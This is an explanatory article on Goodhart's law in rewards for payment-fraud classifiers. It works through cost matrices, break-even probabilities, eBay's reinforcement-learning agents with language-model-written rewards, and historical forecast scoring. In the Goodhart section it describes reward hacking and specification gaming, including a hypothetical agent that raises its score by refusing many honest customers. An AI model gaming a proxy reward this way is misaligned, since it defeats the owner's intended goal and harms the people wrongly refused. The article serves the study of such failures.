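# Goodhart's law in dollar-weighted classification rewards

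## Rewards built from a confusion matrix, and the goal they stand in for

A dollar-weighted classification reward is a score for training an automated system that sorts cases into two kinds, such as fraudulent and honest payments. The score adds up the system's right and wrong decisions, weighting each by the money at stake. Payment fraud is the main example here, but systems that pick tax returns for audit or raise medical alarms pose the same problem, sometimes with another measure of value in place of money.

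The owner of such a system wants little fraud, few legitimate customers wrongly flagged, and perhaps some protection for people who lose small sums. The score is a proxy for this broader intended goal. Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, is the observation that a proxy tends to become a less reliable measure of its goal once somebody starts to optimise it.

### Counting mistakes and pricing them

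These rewards are computed from the confusion matrix, a table of four counts. In fraud detection, "positive" means fraud. A true positive (TP) is a fraud the system flags, and a false positive (FP) is an honest payment it flags. A false negative (FN) is a fraud it misses, and a true negative (TN) is an honest payment it leaves alone. Most familiar measures of a classifier come from these four counts. Accuracy is the share of all cases that are TP or TN. Recall is the share of frauds the system catches, TP/(TP + FN). Precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds, TP/(TP + FP).

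Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* that accuracy weights every mistake equally, but real mistakes seldom cost the same. They compare two classifiers on 100 cases, 20 of which are positive. The first labels every case negative and is 80% accurate. The second catches 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms, so it is 65% accurate. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 9, the first classifier's mistakes cost 180 units and the second's cost 75, which reverses their ranking.

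Cost-sensitive classification means assigning a cost to each possible outcome and choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of its amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Suppose a $5,000 payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent (an example added here, using Elkan's figures). Approving it loses $155 on average and refusing it loses $18, so the bank should refuse it even though the customer is probably honest.

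A simpler way to bring in money is to count dollars instead of payments in the confusion matrix. $TP is then the total value of the frauds the system blocks, and $FP is the total value of the honest payments it blocks. $FN and $TN are the total values of the frauds and honest payments it lets through. Recall and precision can be computed from these totals. Dollar recall, $TP/($TP + $FN), is the share of fraudulent money the system stops.

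### The same score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for each. Training makes actions with higher rewards more likely, and the resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. A score built from a confusion matrix converts easily into a reward because every decision to block or pass a payment falls into exactly one of the matrix's four cells.

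The online marketplace eBay has built agents of this kind. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that screens payments at two checkpoints, one before the card issuer's own check and one after it. At each checkpoint the agent receives fraud scores from older models and either blocks the payment or passes it. Separate classifiers would ignore the fact that the second checkpoint receives only the payments the first let through. The agent trained on about 2.1 million past payments from two weeks of September 2023, of which 28,226 were labeled as fraud. Since the outcome of each payment is already known, a few lines of code can calculate the reward for either action without involving a live customer.

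That system's objective was to maximise $TP minus $FP, on the condition that the first checkpoint should stop more fraudulent money than the second. The paper equates this proxy with the intended goal, claiming that it "directly meets the theoretical goal of our risk business".

$TP minus $FP is one member of a larger family. The general reward has four weights, one for each cell:

R = a·$TP − b·$FP − c·$FN + d·$TN

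For a single payment of x dollars it works out as follows.

| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent blocks | gains a·x | loses b·x |
| Agent passes | loses c·x | gains d·x |

Setting a = b = 1 and c = d = 0 gives back $TP minus $FP. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer eBay system that instead uses a = 2, b = 3 and c = 2 for payments with a known outcome, then caps every reward between −2 and 2. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud* (Vimal, Kayathwal and colleagues, 2021) starts from a card-issuing bank's income. The bank keeps close to 2% of each honest payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraud it approves, so d is about 0.02 and c is 1. The paper adds a second reward for the balance between the fraud rate and the refusal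 rate.

In *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, Shen and Kurshan (2020) judge their system mainly by fraud caught minus fraud missed, so a = c = 1 and the money total excludes honest payments. They track the annoyance from too many alerts as a separate count.

These large differences in the cost assigned to a mistake change behaviour. Together, the four weights determine the break-even probability of fraud, above which blocking earns more reward than passing.

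### A thousand payments

An invented example shows how much a dollar-weighted score can leave unspecified. Suppose 1,000 payments arrive. One is a fraud of $5,000, twenty are frauds of $50 each, and the other 979 are honest payments of $40 each. Three agents each handle all 1,000 payments under the reward $TP minus $FP.

| Agent | Blocks | $TP | $FP | Score | Dollar recall | Count recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
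| A | the $5,000 fraud | $5,000 | $0 | 5,000 | 83% | 5% |
| B | the twenty $50 frauds | $1,000 | $0 | 1,000 | 17% | 95% |
| C | the $5,000 fraud and 100 honest payments | $5,000 | $4,000 | 1,000 | 83% | 5% |

Agent A stops one fraud out of 21 and outscores B five to one. An owner who cares only about the total loss would agree with that ranking, but one who cares about the number of victims would prefer B, which protects twenty cardholders while A protects one. Small frauds can also matter more to the total loss than their size suggests. Thieves often test a stolen card with one or two small purchases before they spend heavily on it, and *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that costs based only on transaction value may let those tests through.

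The gap between dollars and victims also appears in national figures. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), card fraud losses in Britain in 2025 were 11% below their 2018 peak, while cases were 44% higher. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Measured in pounds, this is an improvement, but many more people are reporting fraud and cancelling cards, even if their banks refund nearly all of them.

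The reason the average fell is less clear. The consumer group Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing small payments to avoid the banks' defences, as one would expect if those defences concentrate on large sums. UK Finance credits authentication checks such as one-time passcodes. Neither blames dollar-weighted scoring, and the trend alone cannot show the cause.

Agents B and C both score 1,000, even though B turned away no honest customers and C turned away 100, so that 100 of C's 101 blocks were wrong. The reward subtracts $40 for each of these refusals but nothing further for turning away a person. Because the one fraud C caught was so large, its dollar precision is still a respectable-looking 56%.

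The 2026 eBay agent reached a dollar precision of 55% at a dollar recall of 80% on four months of later payments, close to C on both measures. These figures are compatible with refusing a hundred buyers for every fraud stopped, but also with refusing far fewer, and a reader would need the counts to tell which. Qu and colleagues note in their ethics statement that a false block hurts a legitimate buyer, and they call for human review and a route to redress.

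### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart recounts this history in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

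The first reference to the law is in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, according to a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976. Goodhart describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. Most people now quote Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

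Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The paper is not about payments, so matching each mechanism to a fraud case, as done below, is an interpretation.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest form of Goodhart's law, and nobody can avoid it. If a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, picking the option with the highest proxy value also selects for noise, so the goal will fall short of the proxy. At eBay, a large language model (LLM) wrote up to 400 candidate reward functions for the 2026 system. The researchers trained an agent on each valid one and kept the agent that did best on payments from March. Some of the winner's lead was bound to be luck with the March data. If the candidates had been 400 equally good agents with independent, normally distributed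 errors, the best would still have scored about three standard deviations above the average (also this report's own calculation). The researchers sensibly reported results from April to July, which they had not used to choose the winner.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A fraud agent usually trains on payments that an earlier system approved, because only those have a known outcome. Qu and colleagues describe this approved traffic as narrower and less risky than the traffic an agent handles in use. Good decisions matter most for the suspicious payments that the earlier system refused, and training on approved payments gives no evidence about how well the agent will judge them.

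Causal Goodhart arises when intervening changes the relationship between a proxy and its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of building many windmills where a model predicts strong wind, which alters the wind. Blocking payments has a similar effect on fraud records. Fraud is normally identified through a chargeback, the reversal of a charge after the cardholder disputes it, and a blocked payment can never produce one. Live data therefore can't separate the fraud the agent stopped ($TP) from the legitimate payments it blocked ($FP). The 2026 eBay system trained on 3.91 million blocked payments without a fraud label and 2.06 million approved payments with one.

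The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second party with its own aims. Card companies monitor the percentage of a merchant's charges that customers dispute, and a high percentage brings scrutiny. In an April 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state of Florida alleged that Chargebacks911 had helped merchants lower that percentage by letting them run many small payments through prepaid debit cards, which raised their total number of transactions. The FTC said the service ran from 2013 to 2019 and let fraudulent merchants evade or delay monitoring.

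The case ended in a settlement that November. In a statement to the news site PYMNTS, published in *FTC Bars Chargebacks911 From Using Deceptive Practices*, the company said the settlement was no admission of wrongdoing. A percentage of dollars would have been harder to dilute with tiny payments than a percentage of transactions, but weighting by money has a different weakness, since it gives thieves a reason to keep each theft small.

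Two more terms apply when the optimiser is a trained agent. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers performance on the intended goal. Researchers have also defined it formally, and those definitions matter for estimating the damage. Specification gaming is satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose.

If an agent shifted from B's behaviour to C's but refused 99 honest customers instead of 100, its score would rise from 1,000 to 1,040, and training on $TP minus $FP would reinforce the change. The change is an improvement if the owner thinks one $5,000 loss is worse than 99 refusals and twenty small thefts, and reward hacking if the owner thinks the opposite.

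## Working out which decisions a reward pays for

Anyone with the formula for a dollar-weighted reward can calculate its break-even probability in a few lines, without training an agent. The stated objective of eBay's 2025 system implies that the agent should block a payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds 50%. But two of the rewards that a language model wrote for the same system imply thresholds of about 5.6% and 0.5%.

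### Comparing a block with a pass

Take a payment of x dollars that has a probability p of being fraudulent. Weighting the four entries of the general reward by their probabilities gives the expected reward of each action:

Block: p·a·x − (1 − p)·b·x

Pass: −p·c·x + (1 − p)·d·x

Blocking earns more when the first line exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

p·(a + c)·x > (1 − p)·(b + d)·x

The amount x appears on both sides, so it cancels. Solving for p gives the condition for blocking:

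p > (b + d)/(a + b + c + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It equals k/(1 + k), where the cost ratio k = (b + d)/(a + c) is the loss from wrongly blocking a dollar divided by the gain from rightly blocking one.

For $TP minus $FP (a = b = 1, c = d = 0), the break-even probability is 1/2. An agent that follows this reward will pass a $1,000 payment with a 40% chance of being fraudulent, because blocking it would earn $400 − $600 = −$200 on average. A seller who makes $50 profit on such a sale would probably want it blocked, since passing it brings $30 of expected profit against $400 of expected loss. The two differ because the reward counts a refused honest sale as a loss of the full $1,000 price, while the seller loses only the $50 profit.

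Only the sums a + c and b + d affect the decision. A reward for catching fraud and an equal penalty for missing it are interchangeable because the total amount of fraud, $TP + $FN, doesn't depend on what the agent does. $TP minus $FP therefore equals that fixed total minus ($FN + $FP), so maximising it minimises the dollars the agent misclassifies, which is the same as maximising dollar-weighted accuracy.

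The same inequality applies to a whole stream of payments if we replace p with the fraudulent share of the money. Blocking every payment scores higher than passing every payment when that share is above the break-even probability, and lower when it is below. Neither is usually the best policy, but an agent that learns little else can settle on whichever scores higher.

### Where the amount matters again

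An agent that knew the true fraud probability of every payment would make the same decisions whether the reward weighted payments by value or counted them equally. Dollar weights matter because real agents don't know these probabilities exactly. Suppose an agent gives the same score to 100 payments, of which 10 are frauds of $500 and 90 are honest payments of $50. Fraud makes up 10% of the payments but 53% of the money. Under $TP minus $FP, the agent should block all 100, for a gain of $500. If the reward counted payments instead, blocking them would score 10 − 90 = −80, so the agent should pass them all. An agent that could also use the amount would block the $500 payments and pass the rest under either reward.

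Limited capacity has a similar effect. A small network can't learn every pattern of fraud, and dollar weights make patterns among large payments more valuable to learn. A team of analysts with time for only a few cases a day faces the same choice. The advantage of blocking over passing is

x·[p·(a + c) − (1 − p)·(b + d)]

so the amount has no influence on its sign but full influence on its size. Under $TP minus $FP, stopping a $1,000 payment with a 60% chance of fraud is worth $200 on average, while stopping a $50 payment with a 90% chance is worth $40. If the team can stop only one of them, it should stop the less suspicious one.

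The amount also stays in the formula if some entries are fixed sums. Elkan's bank, for example, loses or gains a flat $20 on every refusal, so its break-even probability for a payment of x dollars is (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). That is 23% for a $50 payment and 2.3% for a $5,000 one. A purely proportional reward can't reproduce this difference with any choice of its four weights.

### A reward built on a bank's margin

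*Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud* bases its reward on log(x) instead of the payment amount x. The agent gains log(x) for refusing a fraud and loses log(x) for approving one. For an honest payment, it gains α·log(x) for approving and loses the same amount for refusing, where α is the bank's 2% cut. All four entries are proportional to log(x), so the payment amount cancels as before. With a = c = 1 and b = d = α, the break-even probability is α/(1 + α), or 1.96%.

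The logarithm does reduce how much large payments count in the total. A $5,000 fraud counts about twice as much as a $50 fraud, where a reward in plain dollars would count it a hundred times as much. But the logarithm of any amount below 1 is negative, so for a payment of 50 cents all four rewards change sign, and the agent earns reward by approving frauds and refusing honest customers. The sums are trivial, but thieves do test stolen cards with very small purchases.

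The paper's second reward, for balance, depends on the agent's last 4,000 decisions. It is a weighted harmonic mean of the share of honest payments approved and the share of frauds refused. This mean is zero if either share is zero, so an agent that blocks or approves every payment gets no reward from it.

This second reward matters more than its role as an add-on suggests. One of the two test sets, a public collection of online purchases, contains about $15.6 million of honest payments and $610,000 of fraud, so fraud is 3.8% of the money. That is above the break-even point of 1.96%, so blocking every payment should score higher than passing every payment. A calculation for this reference from the paper's dollar totals, using plain dollars instead of logarithms, confirms this. Blocking every payment would score about +$297,000 on the monetary reward, more than any of the eight models in the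 comparison. The trained agent scores about −$47,000.

On the other test set, of European card payments, fraud is only 0.17% of the money, and passing everything beats blocking everything.

A bank that keeps two cents of every honest dollar and loses all of every fraudulent one can't make money where fraud is nearly 4% of sales. But the monetary reward leaves out the cost of customers leaving.

### Rewards written by language models

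In July 2025, Qu and colleagues presented eBay's first agent of this kind at a computational linguistics conference. At each of its two checkpoints, the agent turns four fraud scores into a probability of blocking the payment. It is a small network, with three layers of 8, 32 and 8 units, trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

The researchers first wrote a reward by hand, which built in a minimum precision for each checkpoint. They then handed the job to three freely available language models, Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The search ran for about 60 rounds, and each round went as follows:

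1. The language model wrote about 10 candidate reward functions as short Python programs.
2. A code check rejected any that did not fit the required form, and the model wrote replacements.
3. Each valid candidate trained its own agent for about 150 episodes.
4. The researchers' program measured each agent's dollar precision at dollar recalls of 80%, 85% and 90%.
5. The results went into the next prompt in words, together with the best function so far. After a round with no usable function, the prompt included a summary of the failures.

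The "few-shot" prompt contained examples of human-written rewards, while the "zero-shot" prompt contained only descriptions of the variables and the goal.

The paper's formal objective is $TP minus $FP, but the goal in the prompt was a function that would increase $TP and $TN and decrease $FP and $FN, with no relative weights given. The language model therefore had to choose how much weight to give each of the four outcomes, and the only correction came from the precision figures in the feedback.

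The next table gives dollar precision on Test S, a set of 522,105 payments from the second half of September 2023. The baseline is the older model's score at the first checkpoint.

| Dollar recall | Baseline | Hand-written reward | Best zero-shot reward | Best few-shot reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.57% | 69.65% | 73.27% | 73.74% |
| 85% | 58.79% | 64.22% | 69.62% | 71.70% |
| 90% | 51.27% | 55.7% | 57.42% | 58.00% |

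At 80% recall, the improvement from 66.57% to 73.74% means the system blocks about $36 of honest payments for every $100 of fraud it stops, down from $50. This is a substantial gain for honest customers, but not all of it comes from the reward, because the agent decides twice and uses four scores, while the baseline decides once and uses one. The hand-written column is a fairer comparison for the language models because it uses the same two-checkpoint design. Against that column, the gain at 80% recall is about four percentage points.

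### Reading the two printed functions

Qu and colleagues print two of the winning functions, both written by Mixtral. The break-even figures below are this reference's own calculations and cover only the first checkpoint. The agent's actual choice there also depends on the second checkpoint. Blocking early avoids the risk of being penalised at both checkpoints for a missed fraud, but waiting gives the agent another chance to catch it.

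The zero-shot function builds its reward for a payment of x dollars in six steps:

1. It starts with x if the agent blocked a fraud, and 0 otherwise.
2. It multiplies this by 1.2 at the first checkpoint.
3. It subtracts 0.5·x if the agent passed a fraud.
4. It subtracts 0.1·x if the agent blocked an honest payment.
5. It subtracts 0.005 if the agent blocked any payment under $50.
6. It divides the result by x.

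Steps 1 to 4 give a = 1.2, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and d = 0, so the break-even probability is 0.1/1.8, or 5.56%. Step 5 has almost no effect, even on the small purchases it seems to protect. For a $10 payment, it raises the break-even probability only to 5.58%.

Step 6 undoes the dollar weighting by dividing out the amount, so blocking a $5,000 fraud earns 1.2, the same as blocking a $50 fraud. The break-even probability stays the same, because the amount would have cancelled anyway, but the total scores change. In the earlier example of a thousand payments, agent A stopped one $5,000 fraud and outscored agent B, which stopped twenty $50 frauds, five to one. Under the zero-shot function, A scores −8.8 and B scores 23.5. The prompt had described the amount variable as a "dollarwise weight", and the language model used it in every main term before dividing it out on the last line.

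The few-shot function still scales the reward with the payment's dollar amount, x. At the first checkpoint, it gives x for blocking a fraud, subtracts 0.006·x for blocking an honest payment and subtracts 0.15·x for passing a fraud. It then multiplies everything by 1.15, which doesn't change whether blocking or passing scores higher. Blocking scores higher when the probability of fraud is above 0.006/1.156, or 0.52%. Before the multiplier, refusing an honest $100 payment lowers the reward by only 0.60, so the agent can refuse more than $160 of honest payments to stop $1 of fraud and still increase its reward.

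Fraud made up 1.3% of the payments in the training data. If it made up a similar share of the money, blocking every payment would earn more than passing every payment. The paper doesn't give the share in dollars, but blocking everything would still earn more unless the average fraud were worth less than about 39% of the average honest payment.

| Reward | a | b | c | d | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
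| $TP minus $FP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Zero-shot function, first checkpoint | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.6% |
| Log-amount reward | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.96% |
| Few-shot function, first checkpoint | 1 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.52% |

The zero-shot function includes $FP and $FN terms, which Qu and colleagues take as a sign that the language model understood the trade-offs between the outcomes. But the formal objective weights a dollar of blocked fraud and a dollar of blocked honest sales equally, while the two functions weight the first 12 times and 167 times as heavily as the second. Dividing one weight by the other reveals this mismatch, which checking only for the presence of the terms would miss.

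### Why the agents still did well

An agent that acted on a break-even probability of 0.5% would refuse many honest customers, yet the few-shot function's agent beat the baseline at every recall level. This was possible because the researchers treated each agent's output as a score instead of using its decisions directly. They searched for a pair of cut-offs, one for each checkpoint, that would reach the target recall, and then measured the precision. This is close to ex post thresholding, in which the costs enter only when the system turns scores into decisions.

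Under this procedure, only the ranking of payments matters. Suppose an agent gives every fraud a 99.9% probability of blocking and every honest payment a 99% probability. If it acted on those probabilities, it would block nearly every payment, but with a cut-off of 99.5% it would classify every payment correctly. A reward with badly chosen dollar weights can therefore produce an excellent result in the table, as long as training on it teaches the network to rank frauds above honest payments.

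Dividing by the amount x needn't hurt the ranking either. To block as little honest money as possible at a given dollar recall, a system with accurate probabilities should block payments in descending order of fraud probability, whatever their size, because the amount cancels here too. The division may even have helped by preventing a few very large payments from dominating the network's updates, though the paper doesn't test this.

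The policy that earns the most reward always blocks above the break-even probability and never blocks below it. An agent trained all the way to that policy would output only ones and zeros, leaving hardly any ranking to apply a cut-off to. Using the output as a ranking therefore depends on a small network and limited training to keep the values spread between zero and one.

The chosen recall levels also fit poorly with the formal objective. For every $100 of fraud, moving the baseline from 85% to 90% recall stops another $5 but blocks another $26 of honest payments, so $TP minus $FP falls from about $25 to $4 (calculated from the precision figures above). A business that wants to operate at 90% recall puts more weight on stopping fraud than $TP minus $FP gives it. The language models' low break-even probabilities err in the same direction, though 0.5% goes very far.

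It is less clear how much of the gain on Test S would hold on fresh data. The language models received feedback from "test data", but the paper doesn't specify which. It lists a training set and two test sets, with no separate set for choosing among candidates. If Test S guided the search, the winners' published scores benefited from selecting the best of roughly 600 attempts on the same payments.

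The training set also differs from both test sets in its daily number of frauds, and the paper doesn't explain why. It contains about 2,000 frauds a day, while Test S, which starts the day after the training set ends, contains about 50. The researchers must have sampled or labeled the two sets differently.

Test L is better evidence because it covers 6.17 million payments from November 2023 to April 2024, and the same agents stayed ahead of the baseline over those six months without retraining. Their ranking is therefore unlikely to have been just lucky on two weeks of September. But the comparison again matched the recall levels, so it also tests only ranking. It does not show how the agents would behave if eBay let them apply the prices in their own rewards.

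### Tornado warnings and hedging

Weather forecasters met both difficulties in 1884, when a trivial policy outscored a skilled one and the score had a break-even point that nobody had chosen. That spring, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the pooled results.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
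|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% overall. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. He complained that Finley had pooled rare and frequent events "without any system of weighting" (quoted in Beh, 2024, *Looking Into the i of the Storm*). If the payment is TP minus FP, Finley scores 28 − 72 = −44, and a forecaster who never issues a warning scores 0. Percentage correct has a break-even probability of 50%, and a tornado in a given district on a given day is almost never that likely. Finley still issued 100 warnings, so he evidently wasn't trying to maximise his percentage correct.

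The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce answered that November with a short paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. One of its formulas is a profit-and-loss score. Each correct tornado forecast earns a profit P, each false one costs a loss L, and the score is the average per forecast:

(P·TP − L·FP)/(number of forecasts)

This is the reward $TP minus $FP with adjustable prices, 141 years before eBay's version. It also gives a sensible result for Finley's forecasts, which were worth having if a false warning lost less than 28/72, or 39%, of what a correct one gained. Murphy thinks this formula was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth. By 1890, Nichols had proposed separate gains and losses for anticipating or failing to anticipate both rain and dry weather, which covers all four cells of the confusion matrix.

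Peirce's other formula, which became better known, subtracts the false-alarm rate (the share of tornado-free cases with a warning) from the hit rate (the share of tornadoes with a warning). Finley gets 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52. A forecaster who always warns gets 1 − 1 = 0. Gilbert's lazy forecaster, who never warns, gets 0 − 0 = 0 and no longer beats Finley. Meteorologists call a score equitable if every constant forecast has the same expected score when the weather follows its long-run frequencies.

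An equitable score can reward forecasting an event that the forecaster thinks is very unlikely. Under such a score, always warning and never warning must tie, which happens only if the break-even probability equals the base rate. In Finley's data the base rate was 51/2,803, or 1.8%, so a forecaster who thought a tornado had a 2% chance would improve their expected score by forecasting one. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) works through the consequences for a wide class of such scores, including Peirce's.

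Forecasters call it hedging when someone issues a forecast that differs from what they believe because the score rewards it. If the forecast is a probability, a "proper" score prevents hedging because reporting one's true belief gives the best expected result. Taggart and Loveday show how badly an improper score can fail, using the example of an equitable score once applied to seasonal forecasts with three categories. Under this score, a forecaster who believes the chances of the low, middle and high categories are 5%, 65% and 30% does best by declaring the high category certain.

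A yes-or-no forecast can't state how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, so in the strict sense every such forecast is a hedge unless the forecaster is certain. Some meteorologists have described equitable scores as resistant to hedging, but they use the term in a different sense. They mean that nobody can easily raise the score by relabeling forecasts once the results are in. That doesn't stop the score from influencing what forecasters say beforehand.

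A thought experiment by Taggart and Loveday shows how strong that influence can be. A weather system crosses nine places, and the forecaster has the same beliefs about rainfall at each, including a 65% chance of rain and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The forecaster must name a single amount for each place. Under an equitable score, the best amount is 11.6 mm in the driest climate and 0 mm in the wettest, even though the median of the forecaster's beliefs is 2.5 mm everywhere. Developers now use a score from this family, SEEPS, to compare rainfall forecasts from physics-based and machine-learning models. A model can therefore improve its score by forecasting rain too readily in deserts and too rarely in wet regions, with no better information about the weather.

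Fraud rates vary too, so if a payment system adopted Peirce's hit rate minus false-alarm rate, its break-even probability would change with the fraud rate. In eBay's data, 1.3% of payments in the training set were labeled as fraud, compared with 0.16% in Test S. The same 1% chance of fraud would therefore fall below the break-even probability in the training set and far above it in Test S. Taggart and Loveday favour first settling the directive, the rule for turning a probability into a decision, and then choosing a score that rewards following it. For payments, the directive could be "block above 10%", and one set of weights that rewards it is a = 9, b = 1, c = d = 0.

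## Setting the dollar weights, and what they leave out

Weights that reward a rule such as "block above 10%" are quick to write down, but deciding that 10% is the right threshold takes longer because someone has to set a dollar cost for each kind of mistake. For card payments, people usually start with the payment amount and add a few round numbers.

### Fixed sums and percentages

Elkan's bank, from the earlier examples, works this way. For a payment of x dollars, its matrix is:

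| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refuses | +$20 | −$20 |
| Bank approves | −x | +0.02x |

The bank loses the full amount x on an approved fraud because it is liable for the expense. Refusing a fraud counts as a gain because it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. The two $20 figures are illustrations, and Elkan doesn't present them as estimates.

The resulting break-even probability is close to 50% for a tiny payment, where only the two $20 sums matter. For a very large payment, it approaches 1.96%, which is the break-even probability for payments of every size under the log-amount reward.

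*Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial by the software company Probabl, suggests how the fixed sums could be set. It prices the refusal of an honest payment as the cost of customer support, plus the cost of losing a customer multiplied by how much the refusal raises the chance of that loss. With invented inputs, if support costs $2, a lost customer costs $200 and a refusal makes leaving 4 percentage points more likely, the total is $10. The tutorial's code also uses 10 for a refusal, adds an extra cost of 20 for each approved fraud and keeps the 2% commission.

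The next table shows break-even probabilities calculated from these figures. In the middle column, Elkan's cost for annoying an honest customer is $100 instead of $20. The last column is calculated as if Probabl's bank gained nothing from refusing a fraudulent transaction.

| Payment | Elkan | Elkan, with annoyance at $100 | Probabl |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 33.8% | 71.5% | 20.6% |
| $100 | 15.5% | 45.9% | 9.1% |
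| $1,000 | 3.8% | 10.5% | 2.9% |

A bank that changed one round number would therefore reverse its decision on a $100 payment with a 30% chance of fraud. The bank can't look that number up in its transaction records. The number depends on how many customers leave because of a refusal, which the bank would have to estimate from a comparison group or an experiment.

*Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk* (2013) replaced a convention that set the cost of every missed fraud at 100 times the administrative cost of an alert. If an alert has no other cost, that convention implies a break-even probability of 1% for every payment. The paper instead used each payment's amount as the cost of missing a fraud. With an administrative cost of $5, the break-even probability is then 25% for a $20 payment and 0.5% for a $1,000 payment.

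Another shortcut is to weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. This sets the break-even probability equal to the base rate, as Peirce's hit-rate score did, so the rarity of fraud determines the cost assigned to a refusal.

### Measuring from one starting point

Elkan recommends recording gains and losses relative to the owner's position just before the decision. People who think only in terms of costs tend to measure different entries from different starting points. Elkan's example is the cost matrix supplied with a well-known dataset of German loan applications. Lending to someone who defaults costs 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and both correct decisions cost 0.

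The 5 is the lost loan, and the 1 is the profit the bank could have made. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both entries for refusal should be equal.

Suppose the bank has one customer of each of the four types. It makes 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. If it instead has four customers who all borrow and repay, it makes 4. The two results differ by 8, but their total costs under the matrix are 6 and 0, which differ by 6.

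In this case the error makes the totals wrong but doesn't change any decision. The corrected entries are 0 for either refusal, −5 for a bad loan and +1 for a good one. Under both versions, the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default exceeds 1/6, because b + d is the same whether the profit of 1 is recorded as a penalty for refusing or a gain for lending. The software library scikit-learn still uses the 5-to-1 matrix in a tutorial on choosing a cut-off, where the error does no harm. But the matrix would mislead a bank that wanted to know whether its lending made money, because it records four repaid loans as 0, the same as having no customers.

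Decisions go wrong if the reward counts the same money twice on one side only. A bank might credit itself with 2% for approving an honest payment and also charge itself 2% in "lost commission" for refusing one. If it counts fraud losses once, its break-even probability of fraud is 0.04/1.04, or 3.8%, when the correct figure is 1.96%. It would then approve payments with a 3% chance of fraud and lose about $1.06 on every $100 of them. The log-amount reward also counts the commission twice, but it counts each fraud twice too, so the errors cancel.

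In Elkan's card matrix, the two entries for refusal differ (+$20 and −$20). This is consistent with the rule because declining a card payment, unlike declining a loan, has different consequences depending on who was holding the card.

### What the payment amount leaves out

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* chapter warns that misclassification costs are hard to estimate. A missed fraud costs more than its amount if the thief keeps using the card or the company's reputation suffers. A wrongly blocked payment inconveniences the customer, wastes an investigator's time and may hurt the company's reputation.

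Lost business is the easiest omission to express in dollars. According to the University of Delaware, wrongly declined card payments cost American online merchants an estimated $8.6 billion in 2016. Data from that year suggested that banks made as many as 40 false declines for every correct one. At that rate, the precision of a decline would be 1 in 41, or 2.4%.

This figure is close to 1.96%, the point at which a bank that counts only its own commission and fraud losses breaks even. It looks absurdly low to a merchant, who loses the profit on the sale, usually far more than 2%. The bank's matrix omits that loss, so choosing the weights also involves choosing whose money to count.

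Harm to the person refused is harder to price. A reward proportional to the amount penalises refusing a $2,000 television purchase fifty times as heavily as refusing a $40 prescription. But the television buyer can probably try another card or come back tomorrow, while someone with one card and no cash may go without the medicine. People who mostly make small payments get the least protection from such a reward, and many of them are poor. A fixed penalty per refusal, like Elkan's $20, treats customers more equally, but it still measures what a customer's annoyance costs the bank.

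A reward calculated one payment at a time also leaves out deterrence, meaning the frauds that nobody attempts because earlier ones failed. Elkan's gain of $20 for a refused fraud partly allows for this, but $20 is small compared with what a thief could charge to a working card.

### A theorem about omitted values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, any omission from the reward eventually makes optimisation harmful, even if the reward gets the important things right.

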